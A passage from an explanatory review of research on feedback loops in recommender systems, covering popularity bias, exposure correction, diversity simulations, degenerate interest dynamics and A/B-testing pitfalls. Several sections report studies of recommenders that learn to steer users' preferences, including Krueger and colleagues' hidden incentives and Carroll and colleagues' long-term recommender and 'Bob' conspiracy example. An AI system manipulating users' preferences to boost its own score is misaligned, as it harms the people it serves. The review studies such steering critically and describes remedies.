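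They then extended the simulation by adding content creators who shift their output towards whichever of their own items users chose in the latest step. Creators started with a wide range of items and gradually narrowed it under every recommender, including the random one, which learns nothing from users. Popularity ranking and social filtering narrowed creators' output more than the other recommenders did. A catalogue can therefore become narrower because creators respond to their audiences, even if the recommender's weights never change.

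### Breaking the loop

Zhu and Zhao (2022), in *Evolution of Popularity Bias*, come closer to isolating the feedback loop. They started from two public datasets, one of film ratings, and filled in the missing entries to create 1,000 users per dataset with known likes. Users visit one at a time and see 20 items. A user clicks an item if they notice it and like it, and they are less likely to notice items further down the list. A matrix factorization model retrains after every 50 visits on all the clicks so far, so a run of 40,000 visits includes 800 retrainings.

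Their measure of popularity bias allows for some items appealing to more people than others. If 500 users would like one film and 400 of them click it, the film reaches 80% of its potential audience. If 50 would like another and 10 of them click it, that film reaches 20%. Zhu and Zhao apply the Gini formula to these shares, sorting the items by audience size. The result is 0.3 for these two films, and would be 0 if both reached the same share.

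In the simulation with film ratings, bias rose quickly and stayed high, close to the level produced by ranking films by their past clicks. Clicks under that ranking levelled off, and a random ranking eventually overtook it.

To break the loop, Zhu and Zhao showed lists of random recommendations to 50 randomly selected users after every 50 personalised visits, and trained the model only on the clicks from those lists. Popularity bias in the personalised recommendations still rose, but much more slowly.

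This suggests that the loop adds considerably to a bias the model would have anyway. But breaking the loop also left the model with much less data, because people click on random recommendations less often. In a separate test without feedback, Zhu and Zhao trained the model on datasets covering 0.01% to 3.2% of all user-item pairs. Bias first rose as they added data, then fell. Some of the difference between the two simulations could therefore come from how fast each gathered clicks. Giving both models the same number of clicks would make the comparison fairer.

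Zhu and Zhao propose two remedies. One divides an item's score by a power of its click count, and raises that power as the data accumulates. The other lowers the score of an item that a user was shown but didn't click. Suppose the model estimates a 60% chance that a user will like a film. The film appears in third place, which users notice half the time, and the user doesn't click it. There was a 30% chance that the user liked the film but missed it, and a 40% chance that they didn't like it, so the corrected estimate is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 43%. This adjustment relies on the user's own history, so a system could apply it without waiting for new weights.

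### Correcting for what people never saw

Another remedy is to give more weight in training to reactions from people who were unlikely to see an item. Chaney and colleagues briefly tried reweighting and found that it could both raise utility and reduce homogenization. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea in detail for systems that suggest papers to cite or people to follow.

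In their example, a machine-learning researcher sees 90% of machine-learning papers and 60% of physics papers, and has an 80% chance of citing any paper they see in either field. The record then shows citations to 72% of machine-learning papers and 48% of physics papers. A model trained directly on that record will wrongly rate physics papers as less relevant. If it then recommends fewer of them, the next record will show even fewer citations to physics papers.

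Gupta and colleagues prove that feedback loops of this kind arise in a simplified model where items belong to a limited number of categories. The loops worsen faster for categories that people see less often, and correcting for exposure can help reduce them.

The gap grows faster when the system favours its highest-rated items more strongly. Suppose each category's exposure in the next round is proportional to its apparent relevance raised to the power a. Machine-learning papers start with 1.5 times the exposure, and since both categories are equally good, they also appear 1.5 times as relevant. With a = 1, the gap stays at 1.5. With a = 2, it grows to 2.25 after one round and 5.06 after two. Each round multiplies the logarithm of the gap by a, so a is the loop gain for that logarithm. A page that shows only the ten highest-rated items behaves more like a system with a very large a.

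The correction weights each citation by 1/π, where π is the chance that the researcher saw the paper. It also reduces the weight of each missing citation to

(1 − y)/(1 − πy)

where y is the estimated chance of a citation once the researcher has seen the paper. For every 100 physics papers, the 48 citations count as 48/0.6 = 80. Each of the 52 missing citations counts as 0.2/0.52, so together they count as 20. The estimate comes out at 80%, the same as for machine learning.

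A system has to estimate both π and y, but the estimates don't need to be exact. Under some simplifying assumptions, any estimate of π between about 43% and 100% would give less bias for the physics papers than no correction. Gupta and colleagues found more of the truly relevant papers this way in tests on citation data with simulated exposure, and their method recommended more papers from other fields on real data.

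The correction works less well for items that hardly anyone sees. If users have a 1% chance of seeing a video, each click on it counts 100 times. A minute of data might contain one such click or none, so a system that trained on each minute separately would get very noisy estimates. If nobody sees the video, there are no clicks to reweight and only exploration can help.

The citation example also treats every paper the researcher didn't see as a negative. Systems like Monolith train on impressions, so they don't lower a video's estimate every round just because it wasn't seen.

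### Changing recommendations with fixed weights

Some simulations of successive recommendations don't retrain the model. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) kept the model's weights fixed during each run and updated only its representation of the user after each choice. They thought this was realistic because they believed commercial systems very rarely update weights after every observation.

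Yao and colleagues deliberately kept their simulated users simple. One kind always took the top recommendation, another chose at random from the list, and others favoured or avoided items with a certain attribute, such as popularity. They tested these users on a model trained on film ratings and on a large production recommender. The popularity of the recommended items varied a good deal over a run and depended strongly on the users' preferences.

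The popularity of recommendations can fall over such a run even though the weights never change. The recommender never offers an item the user has already chosen, so it may use up the most popular films and move on to less popular ones. Yao and colleagues consider this effect negligible in a large catalogue. A fall here would not contradict the rise that Zhu and Zhao found, because only the model's inputs change during the run.

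### Two simulated years of shopping

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, based their simulated users on purchase histories that Amazon customers had volunteered. The simulation has 2,191 shoppers and uses 1,561 product categories as the items. After a six-month initial period, it runs for two years. Each simulated shopper buys as many items each day as the real one did, but the simulation determines which ones.

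For each purchase, the shopper has a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of picking one of the recommender's top 20 items. Otherwise the shopper chooses from a set in which 40% of items are popular overall, 40% are the shopper's own past favourites and 20% are unfamiliar. The recommender retrains every month on the latest four months of data.

As adoption rose, individual shoppers spread their purchases more evenly across the items they bought, while most recommenders concentrated total sales on fewer items. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox. The effects varied greatly between models. At full adoption, LightGCN, which learns from a graph of users and items, recommended only the 20 most popular items. It reduced the diversity of total sales by 28% and raised the overlap between shoppers by 110%, compared with no recommendations. NeuMF, a neural-network version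 of matrix factorization, barely changed the diversity of total sales and reduced overlap by 33%. It was also the most accurate of the seven recommenders tested.

Both models were retrained monthly on the same amount of past data, so whether the shoppers became more or less alike depended on the model, at least at this interval.

### Did diversity rise or fall?

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (*The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, 2026) repeated the exercise with eight recommenders and added listening histories from the music service Last.fm. After filtering, they had 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners. The recommenders again retrained monthly. This time they used all earlier data during the first year, and after that the latest twelve months plus the initial data.

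The recommenders changed the concentration of total consumption and the overlap between users much more in shopping than in music. SpectralCF had the largest effect, raising the Gini coefficient of total Amazon sales from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 at full adoption. Overlap between shoppers more than doubled for three of the eight models. On Last.fm, the largest rise in overlap was about 15%, and one model slightly reduced it. The music data has 9,254 artists and far fewer users, so two listeners have fewer artists in common to begin with.

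As before, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more even individual consumption by the end. The effect was mild on Amazon and much stronger on Last.fm, where it appeared with every recommender. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed the same users from month to month, individual consumption became steadily less even, no matter how often users followed recommendations. Following them more often gave users a more even starting point but did not stop the decline. The team therefore calls the apparent increase in individual diversity "illusory".

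That seems too strong. Suppose the average Gini coefficient for individual users rises from 0.40 to 0.60 over two years without recommendations, and from 0.30 to 0.50 with them. Diversity falls in both cases, but at any given date the users with recommendations have more even consumption. The right way to find out what the recommender did is to compare them with users who get no recommendations, and the simulations include that case as an adoption rate of zero. If consumption also becomes less even at zero, as the result for every adoption rate implies, the recommender can't be the only cause.

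One likely cause is that the measure covers everything a user has consumed so far, and longer histories leave more room for uneven consumption. A shopper who has bought coffee, bread and shampoo once each has a Gini coefficient of 0. By the time they have bought coffee 12 times, bread 6 times and shampoo once, it is 0.39. The simulated users also return to their own past favourites when they ignore the recommender, which would produce the same pattern.

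A better reason to doubt the rise in individual diversity is that the individual Gini coefficient measures how evenly people divide their purchases among the items they have bought, and ignores how many items that is. A shopper who buys only coffee and tea, ten times each, scores 0. One who buys coffee 12 times and eight other things once each scores 0.49 and so looks less diverse, despite buying nine kinds of item. Barlacchi and colleagues make a related point about SpectralCF on Last.fm, where listeners spread their attention differently across music they already knew but hardly explored anything new.

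The results for total sales are stronger evidence of amplification. With higher adoption, concentration on Amazon rose faster at first, and overlap was consistently higher. Both increases then slowed, which the team interprets as the system approaching a limit, but some slowing was inevitable because neither measure can exceed 1.

### What a shorter interval might change

These simulations differ in how often the weights change and how much past data the model uses, but none compares different retraining intervals while keeping everything else the same.

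| Study | When the weights change | Training data | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Once, or at every step | All choices so far | One training or repeated training |
| Zhu and Zhao | Every 50 visits | All clicks so far, or only those on random lists | Closed or broken loop |
| Yao and colleagues | Never during a run | Fixed before the run | Different kinds of user |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2025 | Monthly | Latest four months | Adoption rates |
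| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2026 | Monthly | All data in year one; then latest twelve months plus initial data | Adoption rates and changes over time |

In their 2025 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues wrote that retraining frequency probably affects the results and that they planned to study it. Their 2026 simulation has a setting for the retraining interval, but they report results only for monthly retraining. The simulation covers two years and 24 retrainings, about as many updates as Monolith makes in half an hour.

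In Zhu and Zhao's simulation, the latest 50 visits make up about 5% of the data at the first retraining but about 0.1% at the last, so retraining twice as often would hardly change the model late in the run. It could matter more at the beginning, when bias was rising fastest. Chaney and colleagues' model also keeps all its past data, so retraining it every second step might give much the same result as retraining it every step.

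A shorter interval would probably matter more with a shorter data memory, as in the two-video example. Researchers could test this by combining several intervals with several memory lengths, giving every version the same start-up period and number of choices. They would also need to control when new items become available for recommendation. With monthly retraining, a new video may wait weeks before the model can learn anything about it, so more frequent updates could spread attention across more videos even if feedback concentrated it among the older ones.

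## Degenerate feedback loops: when users' interests move too

Chaney and colleagues gave their simulated users fixed tastes, but a feed may also change what people like. Someone who sees cooking videos every evening may grow to like them more, click on more and so receive more, even if the recommender's weights stay the same.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models this possibility. The paper works out when a user's interest will move arbitrarily far from where it began, which it calls degeneracy, and simulates how quickly different recommenders cause it.

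### Interest that moves with every click

The model describes a single user. The number μₜ(a) is the user's interest in item a at step t, where an item can be one video or a whole category. It is positive for things the user likes and negative for things they dislike, and it has no upper or lower limit. In the simulation, the user clicks on an item they see with probability σ(μₜ(a)), where σ is the logistic function. Their interest then changes:

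after a click: μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a)

after a skip: μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) − δ(a)

Each item has its own fixed drift, δ(a). Interest in items that the system doesn't show stays the same.

Suppose a user's interest in cooking videos is 0.5 and the drift is 0.01. The user clicks on 62% of them, so each showing adds an average of 0.01 × (0.62 − 0.38) = 0.0024 to that interest. Once interest reaches 2, the user clicks on 88% and each showing adds 0.0076. Interest takes about 300 showings to rise from 0.5 to 2. If it had started at −0.5, skips would have outnumbered clicks and pushed it down at the same speed.

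Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of degeneracy, both using ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, the distance between the user's current and original interests. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in interest across all items.

- Under weak degeneracy, lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. The distance exceeds any given limit sooner or later, but it may shrink again in between.
- Under strong degeneracy, lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. The distance exceeds any given limit and eventually stays above it.

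Each condition has to hold with probability 1.

### When interest runs away

To study the user separately from the recommender, Jiang and colleagues suppose that the system shows the same item forever. Interest then follows

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + f(μₜ, ξₜ)

where ξₜ is random noise and f can be almost any function. Let F(μ, 0) be the chance that interest fails to rise when it stands at μ.

By the first theorem, interest is weakly degenerate if, for some threshold μ°, F(μ, 0) < 1 at or above it, F(μ, 0) > 0 at or below it, and F is continuous at these points. In other words, high interest always has some chance of rising further, and low interest always has some chance of falling further. A long enough run of moves in one direction will carry interest out of any fixed range, and with unlimited showings such a run eventually happens, even if it is very unlikely.

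The second theorem also requires that no single step be larger than some constant c, and that the average step be above some ε > 0 when interest is high enough and below −ε when it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity and eventually stops coming back. Once it is far enough out, it has a better than even chance of never returning, and if it does return, it will leave again.

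The first theorem assumes so little that it also covers users who get bored. Suppose each showing halves a user's interest and then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Interest stays near zero almost all the time, but the noise can always push it a little further out, so the user's interest is weakly degenerate. On average, interest would take more than 10¹⁷ showings to reach 10 or −10, which is billions of years at one showing a second. Only the second theorem describes a runaway that anyone would notice, and it requires that the more people like something, the more they go on to like it after seeing it again.

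### The linear case

The simplest version has no noise:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Interest does not change if it starts at exactly −b/k. Otherwise, each showing multiplies the distance between interest and that point by 1 + k, so 1 + k is a loop gain for the path through the user.

With k = 0.1 and b = −0.05, the balance point is 0.5. After 24 showings, an interest that started at 0.6 has grown to 1.48, and one that started at 0.4 has fallen to −0.48. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.05, the balance point is still 0.5, but the same two interests move towards it, reaching 0.508 and 0.492 after 24 showings. Interest settles at the balance point for any k between −2 and 0. If k is below −2, each showing pushes interest past the balance point and further from it than before.

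The recommender controls only how often the user sees the item. These changes take a day if it shows the item 24 times a day, and 24 days if it shows it once a day. The equation contains no model weights, so a recommender that never retrained could produce the whole rise.

### Five recommenders

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a recommender that shows five items at a time from a pool of 100. They drew the user's initial interests at random between −1 and 1, and the drifts between −0.01 and 0.01. Each simulation lasted 5,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 30 runs. The five recommenders they compared, from the fastest degeneracy to the slowest, were:

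- The Optimal Oracle, which knows every item's drift and shows the five items with the highest.
- The Oracle, which knows the user's current interest in every item and shows the five highest.
- Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws a value at random from each range and shows the items with the highest draws.
- UCB, or "upper confidence bound", which adds a bonus to each item's observed click rate. The bonus is larger for items it has shown less often, and items it has never shown come first.
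- Random, which ignores the user.

The Optimal Oracle was the fastest by far. With every recommender except Random, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

About half the items in Jiang and colleagues' simulation have a negative drift. People tire of these items, since a click lowers interest and a skip raises it. The second theorem doesn't apply to them, and with a drift of −0.01, interest would usually stay within about 0.2 of zero, although the paper states that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. How fast interests move therefore depends on how soon the recommender finds the items with a positive drift.

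The Optimal Oracle isn't quite optimal either. It is meant to maximise clicks in the long run, but it doesn't account for the user's initial interests. If a user's interest in a high-drift item starts at −0.8, they skip it 69% of the time and their interest keeps falling, but the Optimal Oracle continues to show it. This explains why interests under the Optimal Oracle diverged in both directions.

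The speed measure also includes changes in interest that hardly affect behaviour. A user with an interest of 5 already clicks 99.3% of the time, but the interest could approach 50 over 5,000 steps, and the measure includes the whole increase.

### A little noise makes it worse

In runs of 20,000 steps, large random errors in the Oracle's information about the user slowed the process, but small ones sped it up, even though they would make the system show the user's favourites less often.

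Suppose a page has room for one video. The user's interest in video A is 0.9 with a drift of 0.002, and in video B it is 0.85 with a drift of 0.009. With exact knowledge, the Oracle always shows A, so interest in A rises slowly and B is never shown. If the Oracle's estimates are off by up to 0.1, it sometimes shows B. Interest in B then grows more than four times as fast per showing as interest in A, overtakes it and keeps growing. Exploration can therefore speed up degeneracy by uncovering the interests that grow fastest.

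With a larger pool of items, interests moved faster under both oracles and more slowly under the other three recommenders. A larger pool contains more extreme items, and the oracles can identify them. With 10,000 items, UCB needs 2,000 pages to show each item once, and it had not yet repeated its highest-scoring items much by the end of 5,000 steps.

Continually adding items to the pool can stop degeneracy altogether. Over 10,000 steps, about 500 new items were enough for Random and nearly enough for UCB. Thompson sampling needed five new items at every step, the same number it showed per step. Both oracles caused degeneracy at every growth rate tested.

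Jiang and colleagues recommend a growing pool together with continuous random exploration. A video app constantly gains new videos, but if each new cooking video adds to the same interest in cooking, the relevant pool is the set of categories, which grows much more slowly.

### What the Oracle shows about lag

The Oracle receives each change in interest before it builds the next page, so it has no update lag. But it also has access to the user's interest in items it has never shown, which no real system could learn by updating faster. Thompson sampling and UCB update after every step too. The simulation never varies the lag, so the differences between the recommenders come from the information they have and how they select items.

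A rough calculation suggests that, in this model, most of the movement in users' interests would happen without any output-to-weight loop. Suppose the Oracle stopped updating after its first page and showed the same five items forever, an extreme case of a long lag. About half of the items would have a positive drift, and interest in those would keep growing as before. The ordinary Oracle replaces the other half as the user loses interest in them, until interest in all five items is growing. In the long run, the frozen version would still move interests about 70% as fast as the ordinary one. A shorter lag would mainly help the system find growing interests sooner.

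### People get bored

In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) tested the second theorem's assumption about users with listening records for 124 newly released songs. They selected 125,000 people who had come across at least one of the songs 40 times within two months, and counted a song as listened to if the person played it for at least 30 seconds.

The chance of listening rose over the first few exposures, peaked and then declined. In the fitted curve, it starts at about 79%, reaches just under 80% at the twelfth exposure and falls to about 75% by the fortieth. For songs from classic rock albums, which most listeners probably knew already, the chance only declined. Jiang and colleagues' model can't produce a rise followed by a fall, because each item's drift always has the same sign.

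These listeners were mostly fans, since few other people would hear a new song 40 times in two months. Anyone who gave up after ten exposures is missing from the data, so boredom is probably stronger among listeners in general. But tiring of songs doesn't imply tiring of their genre, since someone could get bored with one rap song after another while growing fonder of rap.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, analysed 34 million video views by 7,176 Kuaishou users during one week in 2020. When users watched more videos with the same tag within an hour, they watched a smaller share of each one and spent less time in its comments. Both measures also fell as the gap between similar videos got shorter.

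Gao and colleagues conclude that repetition lowers satisfaction, but part of this pattern could arise without any boredom. A user who swipes after three seconds gets through many more videos in an hour than one who watches to the end, so they also see more videos with the same tag, closer together. The comparison would be more convincing if it held the pace of viewing constant.

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to sequences. Paid participants read comics from five series and rated each from 1 to 9. Two groups saw the same number of comics from each series in different orders, and their average ratings for one series differed by 0.57 points. The sessions lasted less than half an hour, so the order of a feed can change how much people enjoy it well before a daily update would take effect.

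Later models allow for such changes. In *Ex2Vec* (2023), liking rises with exposure to a maximum, then gives way to satiation. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) draws on three effects from psychology, including mere exposure, the tendency to like things more the more often we see them. It cites research in which each extra exposure raised ratings by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. At that rate, a rating would go from the middle of the scale to the top in fifteen exposures, so the increase must slow fairly soon.

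When users get bored of repetition, even a short lag can cause overexposure. In Gao and colleagues' model, a user's satisfaction is their underlying interest divided by 1 + e, where e measures recent exposure to similar videos. Suppose interest is 0.8 for cooking and 0.7 for football, and each recent cooking video adds 0.1 to e. After two cooking videos, satisfaction with a third would be 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, below football's 0.7, so a system that responds immediately switches to football. If the system takes an hour to respond and shows 60 cooking videos in the meantime, satisfaction falls to 0.8/7 = 0.11. Updating the model's inputs quickly could prevent this just as well as updating its weights.

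This evidence covers only two months of songs, a week of videos and half an hour of comics, so it can't show whether a feed gradually changes what someone cares about over a year.

### Could a recommender learn to steer?

The Oracle shows people what they like now, and their interests move as a side effect, which is passive drift. Steering means choosing items for their effect on the user's future interests. The Optimal Oracle can attempt this because Jiang and colleagues gave it every item's drift. A real recommender would have to learn which items change people in useful ways.

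*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether training can produce steering that nobody asked for. A model that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by changing them to make them easier to predict. The paper defines an incentive as existing whenever some behaviour would improve a model's score. The incentive is hidden if the training method wouldn't lead the model to that behaviour, and revealed if it would.

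They designed two small tests for this. In the first, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. The model fails if it makes a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

In the second, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice:

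| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but a learner that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation is like showing an article that attracts fewer clicks today but makes the reader easier to please tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner only on its immediate reward, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

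Ordinary training methods passed both tests. The team then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. Many of these populations failed, especially large ones with short intervals between replacements.

Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but the replacement step favoured copies whose earlier choices had left them in a good position. A copy that switches from cooperating to defecting scores 0.5 once, but in the next round it scores −0.5, below the cooperators, and may be replaced. Cooperation can therefore survive without any copy planning ahead.

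Failures also occurred without a population. In 10 of 30 runs, a standard method called Q-learning ended up cooperating most of the time, although it counted only immediate rewards. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action from its own history. A learner that mostly repeats its last action tends to cooperate after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so its estimate for cooperating includes some of the benefit of having cooperated the time before. This is much like algorithmic confounding. The result depended on a particular starting point, and without it the learner always defected.

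### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, learns to predict what readers will click. When it shows a reader an article at the top of the page, that reader's type becomes more interested in the article's topic. Readers who like the top article also become more likely to return, so the types the site serves badly gradually make up less of its audience.

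Readers' interests and the audience both shifted under ordinary training, because the simulation's rules guaranteed it. With population-based training, which kept the most accurate of 20 models, accuracy improved sooner, the audience changed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader.

Some of the extra change could be passive drift, since a more accurate recommender finds and reinforces people's interests sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared models with the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, but with less change at low accuracy. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because accuracy is partly a result of the change, as readers whose interests have narrowed are easier to predict.

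They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step. A model that makes its readers easier to predict then passes the benefit on to its competitors. Swapping reduced failures in both small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with few learners and very frequent replacement. It hardly reduced the shifts on the simulated news site, where the copies had developed different audiences, so a model that suited one copy might not suit the next.

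### Measuring a shift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose estimating how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict what each user will prefer next. They then run the new recommender on simulated users based on that model and track how the simulated users' preferences change.

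A change in preferences isn't necessarily bad, so the paper compares it with two reference points: the user's original preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. If the recommended items score highly under the user's current preferences but poorly under both reference points, the recommender may have changed the user in an unwanted way. A recommender penalised for such changes is trained on all three measures instead of current engagement alone.

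The team tested this on simulated users who tend to adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. One type of recommender maximised immediate engagement, and the other used reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over time. The table gives the value of the items users chose, judged in three ways.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
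|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender gained 31% more engagement than the immediate one, but the items its users chose had slightly negative value by their original preferences. It moved nearly everyone's preferences to the same place. The immediate recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but less far. Its training did not reward future engagement, so the shift it caused is passive drift. The difference between the two shifts roughly measures how much the long-term recommender steered its users.

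The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30% and kept users much closer to both reference points. The recommender did nearly as well when the team trained it only on users simulated with their learned model, as a company would have to do before release.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which steering users would benefit the recommender, so these figures don't show how common steering is. The penalty also discourages changes that people might welcome, such as a growing taste for difficult music. And random recommendations are an odd stand-in for what a user would have become without the recommender, since no one would normally choose to read a random feed.

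### Looking further ahead or updating sooner

Update lag directly affects passive drift, because it determines how soon a system responds to growing interest or boredom. Steering depends much more on the horizon, which is how far into the future training counts rewards. A company could retrain once a month to maximise clicks over the next year, or every second to maximise the next click.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues use the example of a user named Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, to show why it matters how far ahead a system plans. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but he then comes to enjoy them, so each later one earns 100. A system that counts only the next step would never show him the first one, but with a horizon of more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy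 is to always show them.

A short horizon isn't a complete solution, because it can create other incentives to influence people. For example, a system that counts only the next click isn't penalized for exhausting its users, while one with a longer horizon would count the clicks lost once they are tired.

Fast training often comes with a short horizon. When Kuaishou labels a live-stream impression after thirty seconds, the label can't include rewards from a change in the viewer's interests next week. Updating the weights sooner gives the model no more information about that change. Reinforcement learning can partly overcome this limit by training on an estimate of future rewards instead of waiting for them, so a system could combine a short update lag with a long horizon. Such a system would have both an incentive to steer users' interests and frequent opportunities to learn how.

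Live tests could also select for steering the way population-based training does. Suppose a company runs several versions of its recommender for a week, keeps the one with the most watch time, develops new versions from it and repeats. A version that happened to move people towards interests that are easy to satisfy would have an advantage, even if its training counted only the next click. This effect would depend on the number of versions and the time between selections, whether the weights updated every minute or every day. In Krueger and colleagues' cooperation test, this kind of selection produced steering only with large populations and short intervals. The live tests at ByteDance, Kuaishou and Tencent lasted seven to fifteen days, which would allow at most about fifty rounds of selection a year.

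## Live experiments on the loop through training data

Companies usually judge a change to a recommender with an A/B test. They randomly assign some users to a new version (the treatment) and others to the current one (the control), then compare what the two groups do. But they usually train both versions on a single log of both groups' reactions, so each version also learns from how users reacted to the other. If the new version produces better training data, both groups benefit and the comparison doesn't show the gain. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

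### A better recommender that loses its test

Suppose people watch a video app for 60 minutes a day. A new version fills some places on each page with videos that hardly anyone has seen. Many of these are bad, so people using this version watch 2 minutes less a day. If everyone had the new version, the model would also find enough good videos to add 5 minutes, so a full launch would raise viewing by 3 minutes a day.

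The company tests the new version on half its users and trains both versions on the pooled log. Suppose that with half as many people exploring, the discoveries add 2.5 minutes for both groups. The treatment group then watches for 60.5 minutes and the control group for 62.5. The company measures a loss of 2 minutes, so it rejects a change that would have increased watch time by 3 minutes. A test on 1% of users would also show a loss of 2 minutes, because the discoveries would still help both groups equally.

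Brennan and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Leaving out a term for the size of the catalogue, the outcome for user i is

Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the version that user i has, and β is that version's direct effect. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how much user j's data informs user i's recommendations, and γ measures how much data from user j's version helps user i's version. If the new version's data helps both versions equally, a pooled test measures only the direct effect, which is the loss of 2 minutes in the example.

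The paper compares three remedies:

- **Splitting the data.** Each version trains only on its own users' reactions. In the example, the test now shows a gain of 0.5 minutes. The sign is right, but the gain is too small because each model has only half the data it would have after a full launch.
- **Assigning clusters.** Whole groups of similar users, such as countries, get the same version. If 80% of the useful data for each user comes from their own cluster, the test shows a gain of 2 minutes.
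- **Splitting users and items together.** Treatment users see only treatment items, and control users see only control items. This also halves each catalogue, which adds another error if one version depends more on having a large choice.

### Predicting a change from randomised logs

A company can also estimate the effect of a change without deploying it to users. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses causal inference to do this for ad placement on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The method randomises the scores that determine which ads appear, then reweights the logged data to estimate what a different scoring rule would have produced.

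Suppose the current rule puts an ad at the top of 20% of pages, chosen at random, and a proposed rule would do so on 40%. Pages with a top ad earn 5 cents on average and the others earn 3 cents, so the current average is 3.4 cents. To estimate revenue under the new rule, the company weights each logged page with a top ad by 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each page without one by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which gives an average of 3.8 cents. Without randomisation, the log might contain no pages of the kind the new rule would produce.

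This calculation covers a single pass through the loop. It assumes that people would react to each page as they did before, and it leaves out what the click model would learn from the new pages and how advertisers might change their bids. Brennan and colleagues cite the Bing work as an early recognition that feedback loops complicate A/B tests.

### Dividing the videos as well as the users

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of exploration on a short-video service with billions of users. If the treatment and control groups had shared a catalogue, a video discovered by treatment users could have become popular in the control group too. The team therefore gave each group its own videos, in proportion to its share of users, such as 5% of the videos for 5% of the users. The shares had to match because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would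 hardly have changed it.

The treatment reserved places for new and little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places after a fixed number of positive reactions, and the team counted only the reactions it received afterwards.

| Positive reactions earned without further help | Period | Change in the number of videos that earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
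| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

A temporary boost therefore helped many videos become popular, and some very popular. But training accounts for only part of this. The short-term gap between the groups kept widening, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the treatment group making more successful videos.

To connect these discoveries with user satisfaction, the team ran a separate four-week test that hid a random share of the catalogue from each user. The team used surveys to predict how many people had a satisfying visit each day. This number fell further as the team hid more videos, and the losses grew over time. Su and colleagues infer that discovering more good videos would raise satisfaction. That seems likely, but hiding videos people already enjoy isn't the same as adding new ones, and the team expects the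 benefit to level off eventually.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the training data much better. They trained one model on data from the ordinary recommender and another on data from one that explored. They used both models in the same system, without exploration, so only the training data differed. Users of the model trained on exploratory data were more satisfied, and the difference was still growing after three months. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart.

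This is direct evidence that what a recommender shows can change how well a later model serves people. The slow growth suggests that the update lag was not the main limit. Su and colleagues write that most industrial models receive new weights at least daily. If these models did too, the growth probably took months because data had to accumulate or because users responded gradually.

Exploration doesn't always worsen the results of an ordinary test. The team also tried a gentler method that explores more when the model is less certain. In a six-week test on 0.3% of traffic, it raised positive reactions to videos less than an hour old by 1.5% and increased the number of satisfied daily users. Such a small share of traffic could hardly have changed the pooled training data, so most of this gain probably came directly from the videos people saw.

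### How large the error can be

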